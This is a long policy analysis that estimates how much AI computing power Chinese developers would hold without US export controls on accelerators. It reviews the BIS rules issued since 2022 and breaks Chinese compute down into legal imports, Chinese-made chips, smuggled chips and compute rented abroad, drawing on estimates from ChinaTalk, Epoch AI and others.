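# How much AI computing power Chinese developers would have held without US export controls

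## What is being estimated, and which rules are being removed

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI accelerators, the processors built to train and run AI models. Before that, Chinese companies bought nearly all their foreign accelerators from two American designers, Nvidia and, in far smaller numbers, AMD. They have since used reduced versions of those chips, Chinese-made alternatives, smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries. How much more computing power they would hold without the controls can only be estimated, and the estimates depend heavily on which rules are removed and what else would have limited Chinese purchases.

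### Accelerators and the H100-equivalent

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. Most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Training still requires many such chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says GPT-4 was trained on roughly 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of accelerator Nvidia sells) and cites estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. Running a finished model also takes chips, and the need grows with every user. A developer therefore needs enough total compute across all its accelerators, and adding up the compute of different chips requires a common unit.

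The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in late 2022:

H100e of a chip = the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second

The research institute Epoch AI counts this way, and so does ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed tally in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down chip, for China after the rules tightened in 2023. It rates the H20 at about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 at about 1,979 trillion, a ratio of 0.15. ChinaTalk's totals give the same ratio, with 1,495,352 H20s converted to 223,658 H100e. Almost seven H20s equal one H100e, so the same purchases can look very different when counted in chips than when measured in compute.

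Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI computing power at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers owned or rented a total of about 2.8 million H100e that spring.

The unit works reasonably well for training. A chip in training fetches a block of the model's parameters (the numbers the model has learned) from memory and applies it to thousands of words of text before fetching the next block, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs. The unit works less well for generating text, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read through the parameters again for each one. If memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, is low, the processor sits idle until the data arrive, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s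 Updated Export Controls* explains.

The H20 counts for only 0.15 H100e, but it can be faster than the H100 when serving a single user. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and the chip must read all of them to produce each token. The H100's memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which allows at most 48 tokens per second. The H20's memory delivers about 4 trillion, which allows 57. Arithmetic speed hardly matters here, because a token takes about 140 billion operations and even the H20 could do that two thousand times a second. The H20's advantage shrinks and then reverses as a chip serves more users at once, because one reading of the parameters then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the limit again. ChinaTalk judges the H20 "arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving inference", which means running a trained model.

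The unit has other weaknesses. It ignores interconnect, the speed at which chips exchange data with each other, although large training runs depend on it. It counts the H200, a 2024 Nvidia chip with the H100's processing speed but more memory, as exactly one unit. It also relies on peak ratings, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how nearly Chinese-made chips reach theirs. Age is also a problem. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, past generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years. An accelerator bought in 2021 may therefore still be in the total while doing little of the work people have in mind when they quote it.

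H100e probably understates what Chinese developers can do when they run models, and so overstates their shortfall, because H20s make up most of the foreign accelerators that Chinese companies bought legally. Generous ratings for Chinese chips have the opposite effect. H100e is still the best unit available because almost every estimate uses it, but H100e figures are most reliable as measures of training capacity.

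### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, announced the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered two controls that later debate often treats as one. The first required licences for advanced chips and for computers containing them. The second required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories. For the processors in accelerators, "advanced" meant made with processes of 16 or 14 nanometres or below.

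The limit on chips was easy to design around because it applied only to chips that were above set thresholds for both processing speed and interconnect speed. Nvidia kept the processing speed of its A100 and H100 roughly the same, slowed the interconnect, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. These count the same as the originals when measured in H100e. So for the first year, the controls changed which chips Chinese companies could buy much more than how much compute each chip gave them.

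BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023. It dropped the interconnect test and kept a threshold for total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a data-centre chip needs a regular licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A lighter procedure applies to some chips just below these thresholds. The density test was meant to stop companies from buying weaker chips in greater numbers.

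An H100 scores about 15,800 and was clearly restricted. The H20 scores about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the lighter procedure begins for a chip of its density, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia legally sold its China-specific chips from late 2022 to October 2023 and from about February 2024 to April 2025.

The same package, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Alibaba could no longer equip a data centre in Singapore with H100s simply by ordering through a subsidiary, but it could still rent time on H100s that someone else owned. CSET pointed out this gap at the time, and it remained for three years.

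On 2 December 2024 the US extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Until then, CSIS notes, Chinese firms could acquire HBM in massive volumes, and Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of accelerators, got most of its supply from Samsung. The new rule stopped sales of every generation after HBM2, which dates from 2016, and restricted more chipmaking tools. It targeted the production of Chinese chips and did not restrict the H20 or the HBM inside it.

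On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship H20s to China, according to the company's quarterly results (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement covered the H20 and any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's regulatory filing (Nvidia, 2025). This time the test did not use processing speed. In effect, the government had conceded that speed alone was a poor measure of what the chip could do. AMD's comparable product, the MI308, also needed a licence.

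The ban lasted about three months. Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) reported that in mid-July officials assured both companies they would get licences.

The Trump administration went much further in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, but Nvidia's next generation does not, since a Blackwell B200 has about two and a half times the H100's processing speed. Under the rule's strict conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay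 American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

Permission to sell did not guarantee sales, partly because Beijing had its own views about what Chinese companies should buy. In November 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's digest of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

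The most recent rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers renting. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the terms. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, a small facility by current standards. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Smaller rentals remain legal. A Chinese company may also still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad, a larger gap that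 *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out.

### Three meanings of "without controls"

With this many rules, "without controls" can describe quite different worlds, and estimates that look contradictory sometimes only differ over which world they mean.

The narrowest version removes only the limits on obtaining accelerators. From October 2022 onward, Nvidia and AMD sell China the same chips they sell everyone else, and Chinese companies may install them at home or abroad, or rent them. The restrictions on chipmaking tools, HBM and contract manufacturing (making chips to another company's design, as the Taiwanese firm TSMC does) stay as they were. This is the main case here because it fits the question of how many Nvidia and AMD chips Chinese developers would have bought, and because it requires the least speculation. Nvidia's earlier sales, the buyers' budgets and their actual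 orders all provide evidence for the estimate.

A broader version also removes the limits on tools, memory and contract manufacturing, so that Chinese companies can make far more accelerators themselves. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes such a world, in which China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, buys its first extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019. SMIC then buys many more of these machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips, and ends up a close second to TSMC.

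The broad version is harder to use for two reasons. First, it has to start well before October 2022, because the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block that machine in 2018 and barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. Second, its effect on American sales is uncertain. Total Chinese compute would probably be higher, but AI Frontiers suggests that SMIC might have met Chinese demand with Huawei's chips, in which case Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips from Nvidia than in the narrow version.

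Another question, and the one policymakers usually face, is what would happen if the limits were removed now. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, models a partial loosening in which Chinese companies rent American compute through US hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres). Such a forecast starts from today's holdings, and removing the limits now would not restore four years of missed purchases. Beijing is also trying hard to do without American chips, and the factories have little spare capacity. Lifting the controls in 2026 could therefore have a small effect even if imposing them in 2022 had a large one.

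### The shortfall and the US–China gap

Rhodium Group reports the US–China gap as the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. In its strict-enforcement scenario, that ratio doubles in 2027, from 6 to 12. The controls' effect on China's compute is a different quantity, the shortfall, which is the compute Chinese developers would have held without the controls minus what they do hold. People often cite the gap as if it measured the shortfall.

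To see how the shortfall differs from the gap, suppose American developers hold 100 units of compute and Chinese developers hold 10, but Chinese developers would have held 25 without the controls. The shortfall is 15 units, and the gap is ten to one. Without the controls, the gap would still be four to one if manufacturers could produce the extra 15 units on top of everything else. That remaining gap has other causes, such as the larger budgets of American companies. If manufacturers could not produce more and the 15 units came out of American orders, the gap would be 85 to 25, or 3.4 to one, but the shortfall would be the same. With the controls in place, if American developers bought another 100 units and nothing changed on the Chinese side, the gap would double to twenty to one while the shortfall stayed at 15 units.

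Adding the missing purchases to today's stock would overstate what Chinese companies would have held without the controls, because they would have bought H100s in place of many of the H20s, smuggled chips and perhaps Chinese chips that they actually acquired. US policy is also not directly responsible for every missing chip. If the United States would license an H200 today but the Chinese government blocks the order, the chip belongs to the shortfall only on the assumption that the Chinese government would have let it in had there never been any controls. That assumption concerns Chinese policy, so it cannot be checked against records of US rules.

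### Four limits on purchases

What Chinese companies would have bought depends on more than the law. A simple way to account for this is to treat purchases in any year as the smallest of four quantities:

purchases = min(wanted, funded, allocated, permitted)

- Wanted is the number of accelerators that Chinese companies would order if money and supply were no obstacle.
- Funded is the number they can pay for, together with the buildings, power and networking that the chips need.
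- Allocated is the number that Nvidia and AMD would assign to China, given how many chips their manufacturers can make and who else is asking.
- Permitted is the number that both governments let through, so the stricter of Washington and Beijing decides it.

The H200 in early 2026 is an example of this, with figures from IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. Nvidia had about 950,000, counting old inventory and new production. The American cap, set at half of US shipments, was between 787,000 and one million. Beijing's import approvals were the smallest of the four quantities, at close to zero, and in early March Nvidia reportedly stopped making more H200s while it waited for them. Even if Beijing had approved every order at once, buyers would have received fewer than half of the chips they had ordered,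 because the American cap and Nvidia's supply would still have limited shipments.

Removing the US controls raises only the last quantity, and only as far as Beijing allows. Purchases then rise until they reach the next lowest limit. Even a careful estimate of any single quantity therefore gives only a ceiling on counterfactual purchases. For example, buyers could order two million chips and receive fewer, or have the budget for a million when Nvidia had fewer to sell. The calculation also has to run year by year, because the lowest limit in 2023 may not have been the lowest in 2026.

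The four quantities partly depend on one another, which is the method's main weakness. When buyers fear a ban, they order early and order too much, so demand observed under the controls may exceed what it would have been without them. Companies with more chips might have earned more from AI and been able to buy even more. Nvidia reserves manufacturing capacity well in advance, so it would probably have reserved more if it had been counting on Chinese customers since 2022. Taking the minimum of four separate estimates misses these effects, which do not all push the result in the same direction.

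The formula covers only legal purchases. Smuggled chips bypass the "permitted" limit and count toward what Chinese developers actually hold. Rented compute is harder to classify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, and the two can differ greatly for Chinese companies that rent abroad. Some of these companies rent in Malaysia because they could not buy chips at home, and without the controls they would have bought more and rented less. Excluding their rentals from present holdings therefore exaggerates the shortfall, but including them means relying on the least certain numbers in the subject, so it is worth calculating the shortfall both ways.

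## What Chinese developers hold now

No government or company publishes a count of the accelerators that Chinese developers use. The most detailed estimate, from ChinaTalk in April 2026, adds together chips that Chinese companies imported legally, chips made in China, chips smuggled into China, and chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

| Part | H100e (median) | 90% range | Share of total |
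|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips, which make up about half of the total, come mostly from company filings and shipment reports. The estimate for the other half comes from Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw each uncertain input at random from a plausible range and tally the results.

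The range for the total runs from the sum of the four parts' low figures to the sum of their high figures. The total would be at either end only if the estimates for all four parts were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, a 90% range would be narrower, very roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

### Legal imports

| Chip | Sold in China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
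| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI250X | before October 2022 | 3,000 | 582 |
| AMD MI308X | since 2024 | 32,500 | 21,523 |

Most of these figures are midpoints of Epoch AI ranges, so they are less precise than they look. The A100 figure is the least certain of the large entries because Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere, and ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share. Nvidia's filings contain more information about the A800, H800 and H20 because those chips went only to Chinese customers.

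The H20 accounts for three-quarters of the chips in the table but less than half of the compute. Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for their H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $80,000 per H100e. The same report values one large batch of restricted Nvidia servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100e, at $2.5 billion, or about $18,000 per H100e. H20 buyers were also paying for the chip's memory, but the controls clearly reduced how much processing speed they got for their money.

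The MI308X figure looks too high. It works out to 0.66 H100e per chip, or a TPP of about 10,500, but AMD designed the chip to stay below the 2023 limit of 4,800. A chip under that limit is worth at most 0.3 H100e, so 32,500 of them would add less than 10,000 H100e. Correcting the figure would lower the estimate of legal imports by only a few percent.

The count excludes H200 orders because their regulatory status was still unresolved in April. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, which would raise legal imports to roughly half a million H100e.

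### Chinese-made chips

Huawei accounts for 78% of all Chinese-made compute, according to ChinaTalk, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs (202,000 H100e) and 650,000 of the faster Ascend 910Cs (499,000 H100e). During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The halt in H20 sales helped it do so.

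Nine smaller designers together supplied about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but these total only 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head supplied the most chips, 470,000 (70,500 H100e), followed by Baidu's Kunlunxin (200,000 chips), Cambricon (170,000) and Hygon (160,000). The nine designers' chips average 0.17 H100e each, barely more than an H20.

Unit counts are fairly reliable here because several of these companies report their shipments or are preparing to sell shares. Some counts stop in June 2025, however, so they are probably low. The conversion to H100e is a bigger problem because it relies on rated speeds, which Huawei's chips may not reach in practice. ChinaTalk's range for this part also extends further below the central estimate than above it.

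### Smuggled chips

Every estimate of chip smuggling extrapolates from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found, because nobody observes the whole trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates the 2024 total by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one moves. According to Epoch AI, which later reused much of this method, the inputs were 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, give about 120,000 chips. The full simulation had a median of about 140,000 and a 90% range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000.

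ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000 H100e. The same simulation had given 240,000 before news broke of a single case involving $2.6 billion worth of chips. ChinaTalk also mistakenly counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. About a third of them were A100s, so the total is 103,000 H100e using Epoch AI's conversion. Correcting this lowers ChinaTalk's two-year total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

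Epoch AI first compiled public allegations that chips had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that compute. One is the $2.5 billion batch mentioned above, built by the server maker Supermicro. The other is about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore. The Megaspeed chips may not have been smuggled. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

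Epoch AI then assumed that about a quarter of diverted compute is discovered, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It chose the quarter partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter gives 1.1 million H100e. Adjusting for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived lowers the median to 530,000. A separate calculation based on sellers inside China gives about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

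Most of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate and ChinaTalk's comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled over the two years, against 378,000 in the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figures. But it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the grey market that year, so Epoch AI's mix seems the better guess. The assumed detection rate has much weaker support, and public evidence doesn't settle it.

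Trade statistics may reflect smuggling that was never caught. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the Supermicro batch's price per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would come to about 180,000 H100e. Some of those servers may contain no accelerators, and import and export records rarely match perfectly. But the figure may also be too low, because China records imports by where the goods were made, so a server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia should be counted under Taiwan instead.

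Nanos and colleagues, who work at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, make that point about origin and give a much larger total. They say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Converting power to compute requires two assumptions, the power each chip needs and the chip's speed:

H100e = 1.5 million kilowatts ÷ kilowatts per chip × H100e per chip

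An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and a B200 needs roughly 2. If all the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.1 million chips, or 1.1 million H100e. If they were all B200s, it would power 750,000 chips, or 1.9 million H100e. An even mix would give about 1.5 million H100e. The Supermicro batch provides a rough check. Grunewald estimates that it needs more than 100 megawatts, which implies at most about 1,400 H100e per megawatt, or 2.1 million for 1.5 gigawatts.

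Even the lowest of these results is well above Epoch AI's median, but the SemiAnalysis figure includes most of 2026, while Epoch AI's stops in 2025. SemiAnalysis finds at least about $11 billion of suspect server trade in 2026 alone, or around 620,000 H100e at the Supermicro price. Adding that to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives 1.3 million, which is within the converted range. The two estimates are therefore compatible, although the $11 billion may include some ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis uses private data that outsiders cannot check.

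Other recent evidence also suggests that the older estimates are too low. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, based on two unnamed sources, that one set of deals moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China. That would be half of Epoch AI's two-year total. Public records capture little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public documents, found 56 restricted chips in half a year of Chinese university purchases and $13.4 million of diverted shipments over three years, and says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

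### Rented compute

The largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's count is the compute that Chinese companies use abroad, which it estimated at 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk started from known clusters, such as a very large one in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. It added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and then applied a multiplier for unreported facilities. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

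Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips equal about 37,500 H100e, so ChinaTalk's estimate is equivalent to 27 such deals.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an even wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper end is based on the compute left over after subtracting what American labs rent, so it is a ceiling on what could be available. According to the analysis, a figure near 670,000 is more likely if press reports are accurate. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting in the South China Morning Post, gives about 1 million for 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That projection came out in October, before the November rule on renting.

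The US government also seems to have lacked a good count. In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Chinese companies can probably use this rented compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with each other, inside one facility, so a developer in Beijing can start a run in Johor and wait for the results. The delay would matter if a single run had to be split between China and Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment says that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Restrictions on moving Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay. Rented compute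 therefore belongs in the total even when the question is about training, and much of it is newer chips than Chinese companies can legally import.

An analyst who counts rented and smuggled chips separately, and scales up both totals to allow for undetected cases, could easily count the same chips twice. For example, the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips count as smuggled if they are in China, but as rented if they are in a Malaysian data centre serving Alibaba.

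### How much the demand-side estimate adds

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by a different author, based on the work the chips do. ChinaTalk calculated that running AI models for all Chinese uses, from chatbots to surveillance, takes about 237,000 H100e operating continuously. Business customers who connect their own software to a model account for the largest share, 50,000 H100e, based on the assumption that their use is about 40% of American business use. Some 300 million casual users, who send a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e.

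Chips that serve users spend part of the day idle, so the author divided 237,000 by an assumed utilisation of 55% and got 431,000. The training estimate starts from DeepSeek's published figure for its V3 model, about 2.8 million hours on H800s. The author raised this by half for likely underreporting and scaled it up to some twenty labs with several runs each, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so the labs would need about 128,000 H100e. Together, running and training models require about 558,000 H100e. Finally, the author assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment and divided by that:

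558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e

The match between the two estimates depends on the 20% figure, even though they were not compared until both were finished. The evidence about workloads supports only the 558,000, which is then divided by 20%. That percentage comes from conversations and commonly quoted ranges. At 10% the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to count idle time twice. The author defines the 20% as the share of all chips "doing anything at a given moment", but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. About 271,000 chips are working at a given moment, with 237,000 serving users and about 34,000 training (298 million chip-hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

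Low utilisation is plausible. ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained* describes how companies and local governments rushed to buy accelerators in 2024 and often put them in scattered data centres with little demand. But it is hard to derive a specific utilisation rate from this account.

The workload figures are just as uncertain. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed out that, according to the Chinese government, the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day. At the author's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would take 7.3 million H100e running nonstop, about 30 times the 237,000. The rate is probably far too low, since a chip that serves many users at once, or mostly reads long prompts, can process many more tokens. Because reasonable inputs to this method could give 1.4 million or more than 7 million, it offers little support for the estimate of 2.8 million.

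An official figure is more useful, though it covers only compute inside China. Another reader of ChinaTalk cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If this means 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics on AI compute usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, because an H100 performs about one petaflop at 16 bits, half its 8-bit rate. The three parts of ChinaTalk's estimate that cover compute inside China add up to 1.8 million. The two totals are reasonably close, though the official one may include older chips that ChinaTalk left out, and it is unclear whether it includes smuggled ones.

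### Why Epoch AI's shares are lower

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest US hyperscalers. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e would be 14% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The two estimates differ mainly in what they include, and they disagree much less than these percentages suggest because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

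| What counts as Chinese compute | H100e, using ChinaTalk's figures | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus compute rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's 5% corresponds to the top row and covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that the data track ownership, not usage, so a chip Oracle owns in Johor counts toward Oracle's total even if ByteDance uses it full-time.

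A newer dataset, with results published in October 2026, uses customs records and data on domestic production to track where chips are located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This corresponds most closely to the third row. Customs records can include smuggled chips if someone declared them as servers, but chips that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia or Japan are counted in those countries. The 10% leaves out A100s that arrived before 2022 and includes part of 2026, so it is only roughly comparable with ChinaTalk's 9%.

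The last row is the most relevant to the shortfall because it includes everything that Chinese developers can use, but it leaves out much of 2026. Adding that year's suspect server trade (about 620,000 H100e) and the 40,000 H200s brings ChinaTalk's total to around 3.5 million, before counting new Chinese-made chips or new rentals. China's share may not have grown, because new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies therefore have to add a great deal each quarter just to keep their share.

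### Counting the same demand twice

Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of ChinaTalk's total, and Grunewald puts them at almost half. In the Rhodium Group forecast's strict-enforcement scenario, the United States cuts off remote access, smuggling and H200 licences, which doubles the US–China compute gap. If American compute is the same either way, those three sources must supply about half of the compute Chinese companies would have in 2027 without the cutoff.

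Without the controls, companies would have bought much of this compute openly, so a projection of their purchases already includes it. Subtracting only legal imports from the projection would therefore count the same demand twice. The correct calculation is:

shortfall = P − L − S − (1 − r) × R

- P is the compute in the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.
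- L is the compute they imported legally.
- S is the compute smuggled into China.
- R is the compute they rent abroad.
- r is the share of that rented compute they would have rented anyway.

This comparison leaves out Chinese-made chips because they cancel out if companies would have bought the same number without export controls. They might well have bought fewer, which would make the shortfall smaller.

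Suppose, as an illustration, that Chinese companies would have bought 4 million H100e. Subtracting only legal imports gives a shortfall of 3.5 million. Also subtracting ChinaTalk's figures for smuggled and rented compute gives 2.1 million, assuming that purchases would have replaced all rentals (r = 0). The shortfall is 2.6 million if half of the rentals would have happened anyway, and 3.1 million if all of them would have. The assumption about rentals can therefore change the shortfall by up to 1 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled compute.

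The right value of r is uncertain. Renting is normal in this industry, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Without the controls, though, a Chinese start-up could have rented H100s from Alibaba inside China, and those chips would already be part of P. The overseas rentals that would have remained are mostly those with another reason to be abroad, such as ByteDance serving its users outside China. This suggests that r is well below one, though probably not zero. Companies cannot quickly reverse their decisions to rent abroad, since the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the Southeast Asian capacity for five to seven years.

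Counting each smuggled chip as one legal purchase probably understates how many chips buyers would have had without export controls. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, the money spent on 660,000 smuggled H100e would have bought roughly 1 to 1.3 million at the manufacturer's price, if Nvidia had had enough chips to sell.

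## Projecting Nvidia's earlier share of sales to China

The simplest way to estimate what Chinese companies would have bought is to assume that their share of Nvidia's sales would have stayed where it was before October 2022:

projected purchases = earlier Chinese share × Nvidia's later worldwide sales

Subtracting what Chinese companies actually bought from Nvidia leaves the missing purchases. The method needs little more than Nvidia's published revenue. The choice of share matters a great deal, though, because Nvidia's data-centre business has grown about eighteenfold since fiscal 2022. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2022 covers almost all of calendar 2021.)

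### Which share to use

In August 2023, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that Chinese demand was within "the historical range of 20%-25%" of data-centre revenue, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Data-centre revenue includes accelerators and the networking equipment that connects them.

Kress repeated the range in November 2023, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, but this time it covered China "and other affected destinations", such as Vietnam and some Middle Eastern countries, and only the products that had just come under licensing. It also referred to "the past few quarters", most of which came after the first controls. So 20 to 25% doesn't cleanly measure China's share before the controls, but it is still a reasonable starting point because the A800 and H800 were on sale in China during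 those quarters.

Some analysts use 26% instead. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) uses this figure in its scenarios for exporting a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, and describes it as the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the controls. It matches fiscal 2022, when Nvidia reported $7.1 billion in revenue from China out of $26.9 billion in total.

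That total covers everything Nvidia sells. In fiscal 2022 gaming brought in $12.5 billion, more than the $10.6 billion from data centres. If China's share of data-centre revenue was already between 20 and 25%, its share of everything else was between 27 and 31%. The 26% therefore partly reflects Chinese purchases of gaming chips.

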